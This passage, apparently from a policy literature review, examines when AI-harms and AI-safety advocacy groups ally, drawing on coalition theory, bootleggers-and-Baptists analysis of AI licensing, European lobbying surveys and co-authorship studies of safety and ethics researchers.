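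Stix and Maas base their case for cooperation partly on history. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly about what the field could achieve, above all in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. Stix and Maas argue that this entrenched an oversimplified picture of the field and wasted a chance to engage politicians in its responsible development. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept a high level of consensus on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. These cases illustrate the argument more than they support it, because Stix and Maas chose them to make their point and unity was only one of many influences on the outcomes.

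The argument about AI is that the field was still young in 2021 and would become more rigid as public perceptions and commercial interests settled. If the two camps fought over attention as though any gain for one were a loss for the other, politicians might start to see them as competing interest groups rather than experts.

Stix and Maas suggest four areas in which the camps could agree on measures:

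- Norms about publishing AI research that others could misuse. One camp might worry about criminals and misinformation, the other about the open development of very advanced systems.
- International regulation of military AI, where activists and lawyers from both sides, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together.
- Measures against AI-generated disinformation, since any society that wants to deal with either kind of risk needs reliable public information.
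- Limits on opaque systems that watch people or shape their behaviour. A privacy group fears corporate surveillance, and a long-term thinker fears that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones.

They expect joint proposals in these areas to confuse the public less and to give politicians a coherent programme. They also expect rules with support from both camps to last longer. Such rules would address existing problems, so they would not depend on further advances in AI, but they would also have to remain useful if AI advanced.

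Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be brittle. Because the parties have not examined their disagreement, they don't know where the agreement ends, and it may break down suddenly when a new question comes up. The camps might also agree too early, settling on one policy when further discussion would have led both to prefer a better one. And a carelessly written agreement may rest on phrases such as "responsible AI development", which hide the disagreement without committing anyone to anything. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome and advise groups to agree only on concrete measures.

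They also acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the underlying debate is intractable, and that others might dispute both assumptions.

How easily the agreement breaks down probably depends on who must make the next decision. Both kinds of group can support a law requiring independent audits of powerful models. Once the law passes, an agency must decide what auditors will test, and with a limited budget it may have to choose between testing for racial bias in lending and testing whether models help people make biological weapons. The groups' reasons for supporting the law, which didn't matter while they were lobbying for it, now determine which tests each group wants. If the law names and funds both sets of tests, the agreement is more likely to last, but the groups will have to bargain harder before the law passes.

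### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stix and Maas assume that all parties want good policy. Yandle developed a less charitable theory after joining the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics but found that many already knew it. More surprisingly, some companies seemed afraid that the council would remove costly rules that applied to them.

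Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this with American laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they consider Sunday drinking wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove legal competition for a day. Regulators are also content because the laws are easy to administer. More generally, industries and unions want protection from competition and technological change, and a regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

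Each side gives politicians something they need. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), describes Baptists as the visible side, who give the rule a moral justification, while bootleggers use some of their expected profits to help it through the political process. Bootleggers care most about the rule's details. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because they want less competition without losing customers. They can also rely on the Baptists to monitor enforcement.

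Yandle and Smith, in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014), distinguish four ways the two sides can interact, from no contact at all to a grand alliance. In the covert mode, a company uses moral language itself, as when an industry asks for trade barriers to protect consumers from poor imports. In the cooperative mode, the two sides campaign together or the companies fund the campaigners. Carden, in a review for the Independent Institute, mentions that Walmart gave a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and signed a letter with it and a trade union during the debate over the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law. In the coordinated mode, a politician brings the parties together, as President Clinton did with the housing industry and campaigners for home ownership.

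Reviewers disagree about the remaining mode, non-cooperation. Carolina Journal describes it as bootleggers and Baptists lobbying separately for similar ends. According to Sloboda's (2017) review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, it occurs when one group is divided and a faction sides with the other group. For example, firms with a new technology might join environmental campaigners against firms with an old one. Sloboda's version may be useful for AI, where companies differ considerably in what they sell and which rules they could accept.

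Arkansas provides an almost literal case. Its counties can vote to allow or ban alcohol sales, and Horpedahl traced the funding of these campaigns in a 2021 article for the Cato Institute. When campaigners tried to legalise sales in Sharp County in 2008, one opposing committee raised about $18,000, mostly from churches. Another raised about $56,000 from distributors in Missouri and liquor shops in nearby counties, which would have lost customers if shops had opened in Sharp County. Together the committees spent 94.5% of their money on legal fees. They challenged the signatures on the petition and kept the question off the ballot. A member of the church side denied ever taking alcohol money and was unhappy when the courts merged the two lawsuits.

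Four years later the churches fought a new petition without the liquor shops' help. They raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising and none on lawyers, and lost.

Horpedahl found that most of these coalitions were tacit, and that the opponents of legal sales nearly always lost without money from liquor shops. The pattern fits Yandle's theory, but how much the churches contributed to the victories is less clear. In some counties they formed no committee and helped mainly by speaking to the press, so the shops' lawyers may have been mainly responsible for the victories. The shops may also have stayed out of contests they expected to lose.

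The churches' reaction to the merged lawsuit shows how much moral campaigners can care about their reputations. Another Arkansas pastor was more relaxed, and said he had worked with feminists against pornography and with Mississippi casinos against gambling in Arkansas. An AI group could take either attitude when a company offers support.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until smaller ones close. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require a period of losses, and it can be profitable even if the rivals survive, because they will produce less and the large company can charge more. They noted that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the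 dominant firm.

Their model has one dominant firm that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. If customers' demand stays the same, a small increase in everyone's costs is profitable for the dominant firm when

ΔAC ÷ ΔMC < 1 ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × η])

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the sensitivity of customers' demand to price, and η is the sensitivity of the rivals' output to price. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, ε is zero and the dominant firm gains whenever its costs rise by less than its rivals' costs. With a market share of one half, ε at 0.5 and η at 1, the right-hand side is one half, so the dominant firm's costs must rise by less than half as much as its rivals' for it to gain. The strategy is less attractive when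 customers can easily do without the product.

Many costs of complying with AI rules, such as writing a safety plan, would be fixed, meaning they don't grow with sales. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that traditional theory has concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost works mainly by driving small companies out or deterring new ones.

Suppose a licence costs every AI developer $10 million a year and developers otherwise keep 20% of their revenue as profit. These figures are invented.

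| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Licence as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 50% |
| Profit before the licence | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Profit after the licence | $1.99 billion | a loss of $6 million |

The small developer must find new investors or leave the market, but the large developer gains little if it leaves. If the large developer took over all the small one's customers at the same profit rate, it would earn an extra $4 million, which is less than it pays for its own licence. To gain more than the licence costs, it would have to win the customers of three such companies or raise its prices by 0.1% without losing sales. The licence is more valuable to the large developer if it also discourages new companies from entering the market, since one of them might have become a serious competitor.

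Lawmakers can remove most of this advantage with a revenue threshold. If the licence applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, the small developer would pay nothing and a company just above the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue. A large developer that still supported the licence would need some other reason, such as concern about safety or fear of a stricter law.

### The calls for AI licensing in 2023

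Yandle applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that an agency should license powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing and compared it to a driving test. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called more generally for good regulation.

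Yandle saw Altman as both Baptist and possible bootlegger. The moral appeal rested on warnings about catastrophe, including the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman signed. The possible financial motive was that an established company could help write standards that would apply to everyone else. Yandle acknowledged that Altman's appeal might be altruistic.

Yandle also objected to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products together with regulators. Competitors could learn what the others were developing, and Yandle feared that they would start acting like a cartel and that radically new products would never appear.

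The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, instead treats AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that the advocates may be entirely sincere and that some people in the companies may share their concerns, but argues that rules that burden small companies will have the same effect whatever their motives. It also argues that the leading companies have a motive to seek protection because the market is very competitive, with the lead changing hands among five or six companies.

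Competition among the leading firms could also weaken the motive. Salop and Scheffman's model has a single dominant firm, which gets all the benefit when its rivals' costs rise. Five or six leading firms would have to share that benefit, and each could leave the lobbying to the others.

Neither Yandle's article nor R Street's shows that any company supported licensing to harm its competitors. Altman's testimony is equally consistent with real concern, a wish for good publicity, and an attempt to head off stricter regulation. A company also gives up very little by testifying, so what the companies later funded and lobbied for is better evidence of their motives.

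### Can a profitable rule be a good one?

A rule can be good even if a bootlegger supports it. Salop and Scheffman note that customers may be better off even at a higher price if a costly measure makes them value the product more. A safety test that excluded dangerous AI systems could benefit both the public and the largest developers.

Two of Yandle's examples show that a rule can benefit an industry with or without achieving what environmentalists want. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal, to install expensive scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. This pleased producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups, but air quality suffered in some cases. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging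 and drove up the price of timber. Weyerhaeuser, which had its own forests, reported quarterly earnings 81% above the previous year's. The restrictions also gave environmentalists what they wanted by protecting the owl's habitat.

It is therefore useful to compare the rule as passed with the rule the moral campaigners would have written alone. The requirement for scrubbers on plants that burned clean coal is hard to explain without the influence of eastern coal producers, whereas environmentalists would probably have wanted the owl's forests protected no matter who profited. For an AI licence, the comparison would involve checking whether the tests measure real dangers and whether the rule covers small companies whose systems pose none.

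Yandle's theory also does not easily explain rules that nobody profits from. Yandle and Smith compared moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to a sailboat without a breeze. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, replied that laws against price gouging after natural disasters pass because voters are angry, with little help from any industry. By 1999 Yandle was joking that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once you know the theory. That is a weakness of the theory, because almost any rule benefits some company, so an observer who looks for a bootlegger will usually find one.

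For AI, both kinds of advocacy group are Baptists, so the theory doesn't directly predict whether they will ally, but it does suggest how they could fall out. If the licences FLI asks for had a high fixed cost, they could reduce the danger that worries FLI while strengthening the companies AI Now wants to weaken. AI Now could then oppose the licences without doubting FLI's sincerity.

### What each theory predicts

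A fight to stop a federal ban on state AI laws can't distinguish between most of these theories, because a strong opponent, a defensive aim and a shared venue all push AI harms groups and AI safety groups together. Better tests are whether the groups keep working together after the threat has passed, and whether they can pass a new law together rather than defend existing ones. They should do both if they share beliefs, but not if only the emergency united them.

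| Theory | Harms-focused and safety-focused groups should cooperate when | They should separate when |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy coalition framework | Their policy core beliefs agree, and then for years and on many bills | Their policy core beliefs differ, except on secondary matters |
| Cost-benefit account | A strong but beatable opponent threatens both and the aim is narrow | The aim widens into a joint programme, or the opponent offers one side a deal |
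| Venue choice | Someone tries to close an institution that both use | One side finds a friendlier venue, or the threat affects only the other side |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | A concrete, urgent measure serves both sets of reasons | Officials must decide something that the agreement left open |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | No direct prediction, but companies may support whichever group's proposals would profit them | A rule that reduces catastrophic risk also strengthens the largest companies |

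## Statistical and network studies of who allies with whom

Researchers have tested parts of these theories on thousands of organisations, mostly in Europe and the United States and in fields such as transport, pensions and the environment. Lobbying researchers survey or interview groups about their coalitions and look for what allied groups have in common. Network researchers record which organisations work together or take the same positions, and try to explain the pattern.

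### Coalitions of business groups and campaigners

Beyers and De Bruycker (2018), in *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, studied when business groups and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) join the same coalition. They used 143 interviews with interest groups about 72 policies that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. NGOs that depended relatively little on their members' support were strongly inclined to form coalitions. Coalitions of business groups and NGOs usually appeared in policy areas the public cared about and on issues with plenty of media coverage.

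An earlier conference paper on the same interviews, *When politics makes strange bedfellows* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2015), shows that mixed coalitions were rare. Interviewers asked each organisation whether it had explicitly agreed with others to coordinate its lobbying on a proposal. In 56 cases it had not, in 68 it had allied only with organisations of its own kind, and in 16 (11%) it had joined a mixed coalition. In one mixed coalition, the European Environmental Bureau worked with an association of household appliance makers on a directive about electrical waste.

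Two results in the conference paper bear on the theory that groups weigh the benefits of an alliance against its drawbacks. Groups that wanted to block or rewrite most of a proposal joined mixed coalitions more often than groups that supported it, as one would expect if defensive alliances have smaller drawbacks. Members also seemed to restrain their leaders from joining. A group with no income from members had a predicted 28% chance of joining a mixed coalition, while a group funded entirely by its members had a 7% chance.

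With only sixteen cases, however, the estimates are imprecise. Groups that opposed a proposal had an estimated 12 times the odds of supporters of joining a mixed coalition rather than none, but the margin of error runs from less than 2 times to about 80 times. The result on media coverage was even less stable. In 2015 De Bruycker and Beyers found that coverage had no significant effect on mixed coalitions, and they suggested that publicity might deter leaders whose members would notice the odd partner. By 2018 they were reporting that mixed coalitions emerge on issues with substantial coverage. Both results came from the same interviews, so the link to publicity needs support from other data.

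The study also counted a coalition as mixed only if it contained both business groups and NGOs, which is a different division from the one between AI groups. An alliance between AI Now and FLI would count as homogeneous because both are NGOs, however much they disagree about extinction. The closer parallel in AI would be an alliance between a campaign group and a technology company.

### Fear of losing influence or money

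In *United in fear*, Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) ask why interest groups often form coalitions when most studies find that groups in coalitions are no more successful than others, and some find that they are less successful. They argue that weak groups form coalitions because they are weak, while strong groups prefer to work alone so they can keep their demands intact and take all the credit.

They tested this by surveying about 3,000 interest groups in Belgium, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden and at European Union level. They asked how often in the past year each group had helped to establish coalitions with like-minded organisations, whether it had more or less influence than its potential allies, and how severely falling funding threatened its survival.

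Groups that felt weaker than their potential allies or feared running out of money formed coalitions more often. Of the groups that thought themselves weaker, 30% formed coalitions more than once every three months, compared with 15% of those that thought themselves stronger. Of the groups that were very afraid of running out of money, 38% formed coalitions at least once every three months, compared with 24% of less worried groups. These relationships held after Hanegraaff and Pritoni accounted for budget, group type, professional staff and country.

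The effects are modest. The correlations were 0.11 and 0.12, so each fear on its own accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in how often groups formed coalitions. On a five-point scale of frequency, the predicted score rose from 2.3 for groups that felt strong to 2.6 for groups that felt weak.

NGOs appeared to form coalitions more often than business groups, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the two fears. Richer groups formed slightly more coalitions than poorer groups, which seems to contradict the theory. Hanegraaff and Pritoni argue that groups judge their strength against their direct rivals, so a rich group can feel weak if its rivals are richer.

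The survey found that groups facing more competition for resources formed more coalitions. Alliance theory gives a reason to expect the reverse, since a group competing for money may avoid partners who could blur its identity in the eyes of donors. Rivalry over foundation grants therefore may not be enough to keep harms-focused and safety-focused groups apart. But the survey question covered only like-minded partners, and a group that is short of money may well turn first to the groups most like it.

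In the same survey, about 71% of groups had produced joint statements or position papers with others, and 53% had coordinated political strategies. Only 23% had shared staff, 22% had raised funds together, and 20% had swapped lists of supporters. AI groups that sign one another's letters but keep separate budgets are behaving like most interest groups.

If weak groups are more likely to ally, a simple comparison of success rates can make alliances look harmful even when they help. In a hypothetical case, an alliance raises any group's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but most weak groups ally and most strong ones don't. Allied groups could still succeed less often than unallied ones because they were weaker to begin with.

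| | Weak groups | Strong groups | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an alliance | 80 groups, 30% succeed | 20 groups, 60% succeed | 36% succeed |
| Alone | 20 groups, 20% succeed | 80 groups, 50% succeed | 44% succeed |

Allied groups succeed less often overall, even though each gained from its alliance. Some studies that found no benefit from coalitions may have missed such gains. But the survey did not measure success, so it can't show how large this problem is, and alliances may also fail because compromise weakens their demands.

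### When diverse coalitions win

A coalition's composition may matter more than its existence. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom to see whether they got the policies they wanted. Diversity here means the range of social and economic interests in a coalition, which might include both business associations and NGOs.

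More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than less diverse ones on issues that attracted many lobbying organisations, but less successful on issues that attracted few. Junk gives two reasons why attention might make the difference. When many groups are watching, policymakers worry more about the political consequences of a decision without broad support, so a signal of agreement across interests matters more to them. Strong competition also gives coalition members more reason to overcome their differences. On issues that get little attention, members still find it difficult to work together, but few people notice the breadth of support.

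The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws looks like a crowded issue of this kind, since one letter against a bill had more than a hundred signatories in June 2026. Unions, civil rights organisations and safety-focused groups that opposed the bill together could have shown Congress how broad the opposition was. A dispute over what an agency should tell auditors to test would attract far fewer lobbyists. If Junk's pattern applies, the same alliance could help these groups in Congress but hurt them at the agency.

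American evidence makes the second half of that prediction less certain. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) analysed comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different kinds of organisation, but not those of coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Most agency rules attract much less attention than a bill in Congress, so under that prediction diversity might have hurt these coalitions. American agencies may respond to diversity differently from European governments, or signing a comment may take so little work that a diverse coalition has few difficulties to overcome.

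The result on bipartisanship also suggests that a coalition's best membership depends on the venue, since a bill's sponsors often need votes from both parties and an agency doesn't. Heaney and Leifeld (2018), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that bipartisanship may also lead members to contribute more, if they take it as a sign that the coalition will win. That would reduce free riding, which shared beliefs alone do not prevent.

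### Groups that talk to their opponents

In most lobbying research, allies are groups that want the same result on an issue, even if they agree on nothing else. *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2026) instead examines contact between groups whose goals conflict. Its survey data cover about 2,000 interest groups in Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden. The groups reported how often they networked with organisations that had "conflicting interests".

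About 58% never had contact across the divide, 24% had it about once a year, 11% about once every three months, and only 1% every week. Such contact is fairly common, but few have it regularly.

Hanegraaff and colleagues explain it by the long-term advantages of being a broker. Policymakers want workable compromises, so they may give a group that can negotiate with the other side a permanent place in their consultations. Denmark's "green tripartite", in which an environmental organisation negotiated with business associations, helped prepare the way for a tax on farm emissions. A group that works on many issues can also compromise on one in return for goodwill on the next.

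The survey results broadly fit. Groups that prioritised lobbying and representing members before government had more contact with opponents than groups with other priorities, such as providing services. Contact was also higher among groups that spent a larger share of their lobbying on direct contact with policymakers, and among groups active in more policy areas. Groups that often worked with allies also talked more to opponents, which suggests that some organisations are better connected in general.

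Citizen groups had less contact with opponents than business groups did, while trade unions and professional associations didn't differ from business groups. Hanegraaff and colleagues think the difference lies in what supporters will tolerate. Union members expect their union to bargain with employers, but members of Amnesty International would probably not forgive it for working with an arms manufacturer.

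Yet members' influence over a group's policy positions made no significant difference. This seems at odds with the earlier finding that reliance on members' money discourages mixed coalitions. Perhaps leaders worry more about members withholding money than about members voting on a position paper. The two studies also measured different things, and an occasional conversation with an opponent is easier to defend than an explicit agreement to lobby with one.

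Most harms-focused and safety-focused groups are citizen groups, so this research gives a reason to expect them to be cautious about unpopular partners. It also suggests that the organisations that lobby lawmakers directly on many subjects will make contact first. ARI and the Leadership Conference fit that description better than a group with a single demand, and both signed the workers' letter to Congress in 2026. That letter is only one example, though, and harms-focused and safety-focused groups are often rivals who want similar laws rather than opponents in the survey's sense.

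### Similar beliefs in networks

Network data allow a more direct test of whether like-minded groups seek each other out, a tendency called homophily. Researchers can compare the ties that exist between organisations with all the ties that could exist. If homophily is strong, organisations with similar beliefs should have many more ties to each other than chance would produce.

In the review by Pritoni and colleagues, support for the idea that politically close groups ally (homophily) is mixed and depends on the method. Nine of the eleven hypotheses about it came from network analyses published in the 2010s, and five of those were supported. The other two were tested with conventional statistics, and both were supported. The nine hypotheses came from a handful of articles, so they are not independent tests, but network analysis is the method best suited to the question.

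Similar work may also bring the groups together. Zafonte and Sabatier (1998) linked advocacy coalitions to overlapping functional roles, meaning that organisations with similar jobs in a policy field tend to ally. Two NGOs that at first agree only in part may still have practical reasons to support each other, and their positions may then become more alike. A harms-focused group and a safety-focused group that both lobby Congress for audits have overlapping roles even if they disagree about extinction risk.

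This raises the question of whether groups work together because they share beliefs or come to share beliefs by working together. Much of the research takes beliefs as given and uses them to explain who works with whom, as Henry, Lubell and McCoy (2011) did for regional planning in California. Leifeld and Brandenberger (2024), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates*, instead tried to explain where shared beliefs come from.

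The study covers the German debate of the 1990s about how to pay for public pensions as the population aged. From 1,842 articles in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a centre-right newspaper, coders extracted 6,704 statements made by 245 organisations between 1993 and 2001. Each statement supported or rejected one of 69 policy ideas, such as a higher pension age. On any day, each organisation could have supported or rejected any idea, which makes 245 × 69 × 2 = 33,810 possible statements. The model compares the statements that the newspaper reported with those it could have reported but did not, and estimates how earlier statements changed the odds of later ones. The weight given to an earlier statement halves every 20 days.

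The model tests three ways in which an organisation might choose its position:

- **Bonding.** It follows a few others with whom it has already agreed on many ideas.
- **Bridging.** It follows many others with whom it has agreed on at least one other idea, even if they are not close.
- **Repulsion.** It takes the opposite side from organisations it has opposed before.

The bridging score is a fraction:

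bridging = (recent statements for this position by organisations with some past agreement) ÷ (all recent statements by others on this idea)

Suppose ten organisations have each spoken once, equally recently, about a higher pension age, with five in support and five opposed. If a charity has agreed with four of the supporters and two of the opponents on other issues, its bridging score is 4/10 for supporting a higher pension age and 2/10 for rejecting it, so the bridging effect pulls it towards support.

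All three effects were positive and statistically significant, but they varied over time. Bridging sometimes disappeared from 1998 onwards, when the debate had become polarised around a national election. Bonding and repulsion were inconsistent before 1997. Unlike interest groups, government bodies tended to avoid positions that had spread through bridging, possibly to protect their role as mediators.

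The model could also predict new statements to some extent. It got the organisation, idea, stance and exact day right in 5% of its forecasts, and in 37% when Leifeld and Brandenberger allowed an error of five days.

If AI policy works the same way, groups that agree on audits might become more willing to adopt each other's positions on other issues, such as liability. Public quarrels could instead spread an old disagreement to new issues. Both could happen at the same time, and the German case suggests that bridges between groups matter less once a debate has polarised.

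The evidence for learning is indirect, however. Leifeld and Brandenberger acknowledge that policies may come in ideological packages. Two unions that have always favoured generous pensions will support the same new proposals without copying each other, and their statements will look like bonding. Agreement between two organisations' statements in a newspaper also does not show that they have ever spoken to each other.

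Homophily may also be weaker where a policy field is young, as the Swiss study of new subsystems suggested.

### Evidence on the devil shift

Repulsion resembles the devil shift but is a weaker claim, because it means only that organisations which have disagreed go on disagreeing. To show a devil shift, researchers would also have to show that an organisation overestimates its opponents' power or malice, which requires an independent measure of what those opponents are like. Fischer and colleagues (2016), who studied the conditions that produce the devil shift, are among those who have described distrust between rival coalitions. Distrust is easier to establish than exaggeration, because an organisation can have good reason to distrust its opponents.

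The effects of fearing an opponent are also less clear than the advocacy coalition framework suggests. In the framework, people who think their opponents are powerful draw closer to their allies and talk less to the other side. But a 2019 study of Italian interest groups by Pritoni found that groups that felt threatened by their rivals' influence were more likely to network with them. Pritoni tentatively suggests that these groups avoid an open fight they expect to lose, and compromise to keep their place in policymaking.

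Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had long conflicts in mind. An interest group that deals with the same ministry on many subjects has more to lose from an open conflict. A harms-focused group that sees the safety-focused side as rich and well connected may therefore have a reason to talk to it if the group relies on regular access to lawmakers, or to stay away if it relies on supporters who see that side as a front for the AI companies.

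### What the designs cannot show

Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Hanegraaff and colleagues point out that a willingness to compromise may help a group gain access to policymakers, but that access may also make the group more willing to compromise. Fear and alliances could also affect each other, since a group that works mainly through coalitions may become less visible to donors and then worry more about money. Surveys that question each group only once can't distinguish between these possibilities.

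Studies also differ in how they define a coalition. Of the 80 articles that Pritoni and colleagues reviewed, 59 counted groups as a coalition if they coordinated their behaviour, 12 if they took the same side, and 6 only if they had a formal organisation. Groups that lobbied for the same side without coordinating would count as a coalition in the 12 articles but not in the 6.

| Study | What counted as cooperation or agreement | What the measure misses |
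|---|---|---|
| Beyers and De Bruycker | An explicit agreement to coordinate on one EU proposal | Differences in belief within the NGO side |
| Hanegraaff and Pritoni | Establishing coalitions with like-minded organisations in the past year | Alliances between groups that usually disagree |
| Hanegraaff and colleagues | Networking with organisations that have conflicting interests | The purpose of the contact, and attempts that failed |
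| Junk | Active coalitions on 50 issues | Coalitions that collapsed early or never formed |
| Dwidar | Comments on a rule that several organisations signed | Cooperation that left no joint comment |
| Leifeld and Brandenberger | The same stance in newspaper reports | Whether the organisations had any contact |

Much of the evidence also depends on what one person in each organisation remembers and chooses to report. The European surveys did not ask the other party to confirm a tie. Respondents may also differ on whether a short conversation at a conference counts as networking. About 62% of the organisations sent the survey for the brokerage study never replied, and well-connected groups may have been more likely to answer.

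The most serious omission for understanding alliances between unlike groups is probably the alliances that never formed. The members of an existing diverse coalition were already able to work together, so its success on a crowded issue doesn't show that any two unlike groups would do as well if persuaded to join forces. Groups that discussed an alliance and gave up would be the most informative cases, but they leave no coalition to study.

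Survey experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides which potential partners respondents see. Junk and Aizenberg proposed one in *Teaming up with strangers?* because earlier research on the choice to cooperate was correlational. The title of the published version, *Strange bedfellows, no thanks!* (Junk and Aizenberg, 2025), suggests that respondents were wary of unfamiliar partners. These experiments show what people say they would do, but a lobbyist facing a hostile bill may be less choosy.

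The evidence is also geographically narrow. Of the 80 articles in the review, 41 covered the United States and 25 the European Union, with only one each on Canada and Australia. Most of the countries in the survey by Hanegraaff and Pritoni have corporatist traditions, in which the state gives selected organisations a regular role in policymaking. Weak groups there may need allies to gain any access to policymakers, whereas American groups can often reach lawmakers in other ways. The network evidence on beliefs comes largely from disputes over planning, pensions and the environment, where organisations usually know whether they stand to gain or lose. AI groups disagree about a catastrophe that has not happened, and it is unclear how that changes their choice of partners.

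### How much beliefs matter

The two literatures give different answers partly because they define agreement differently. Lobbying researchers usually mean agreement about the decision at hand, such as whether a bill should pass, while in the advocacy coalition framework it means agreement on the policy core. The European survey on fear covered only coalitions with like-minded organisations, so it could not have shown that shared beliefs are unimportant. Its results show what else leads groups to ally when they already agree to some extent.

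The lobbying studies and the framework also cover different lengths of time. The Brussels interviews covered single proposals, and the surveys covered a group's current or recent behaviour. The framework's claim about stable coalitions applies to a decade or so. A temporary alliance between groups with different policy cores is consistent with both, and the lobbying studies can't show whether such alliances last.

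The German pension debate lasted long enough to give some idea of how stable coalitions are. Leifeld and Brandenberger describe camps that were distinguishable on average but sometimes broke up and sometimes grew closer together. These camps were less stable than the advocacy coalition framework expects, but they were defined by shared opinion, and organisations that had worked together might have stayed together for longer.

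To predict an alliance, someone who relied on the framework would first ask what the two groups believe, while someone who relied on the lobbying studies would first ask whether the issue is prominent and contested, how weak the groups feel and whether a third party can introduce them. The counts in the review by Pritoni and colleagues favour the second approach for predicting whether groups will join a coalition.

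For AI, that makes a prominent fight over a bill a better predictor than similar beliefs of whether harms-focused and safety-focused groups will sign the same letter. Similar beliefs may matter more for whether the groups still work together several years later, but none of the lobbying surveys measured that.

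## Measurements of the distance between the two AI groups

The lobbying surveys did not compare harms-focused and safety-focused AI groups, so they can't show how far apart they are or whether the distance keeps them from working together. Other researchers have measured parts of this. Some have looked at who writes papers together, others have sorted organisations by what they told governments, and one team has compared individual experts' arguments.

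### Who writes papers with whom

The largest study covers researchers, not lobbying groups. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They define ethics to include bias, accountability and privacy, which roughly matches the concerns of harms-focused groups. Their definition of safety includes the control and reliability of AI systems as well as catastrophic risk.

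They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "predictive policing". A language model read the title and abstract of each paper that matched and rejected those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

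safety score = safety keywords matched ÷ all safety and ethics keywords matched

Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety (2,874 papers) and those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959). The other 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way across all of that author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. Among collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but lowers the percentage for both sides. The percentages work out to about 469 collaborations between safety authors, 362 between ethics authors and 169 across the divide for every 1,000 collaborations. If the same authors had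 chosen partners regardless of side, only about half of the collaborations would have been within one side.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints explain the separation. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from present harms, and some engineers say that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. The co-authorship data can't be used to test either explanation.

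The abstract also reports that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, but the results behind this figure are about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many chains passed through the best-connected people. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

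| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the sides that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between the sides that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Having only a few brokers is therefore mostly a feature of co-authorship in general, where a small number of prolific people link everyone else. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero. They took this as a sign that the link between the fields is fragile, but the share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

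There is stronger evidence for a distance between the two sides, but the distance is modest. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers could reach each other, compared with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By that measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

### What the labels and conferences distort

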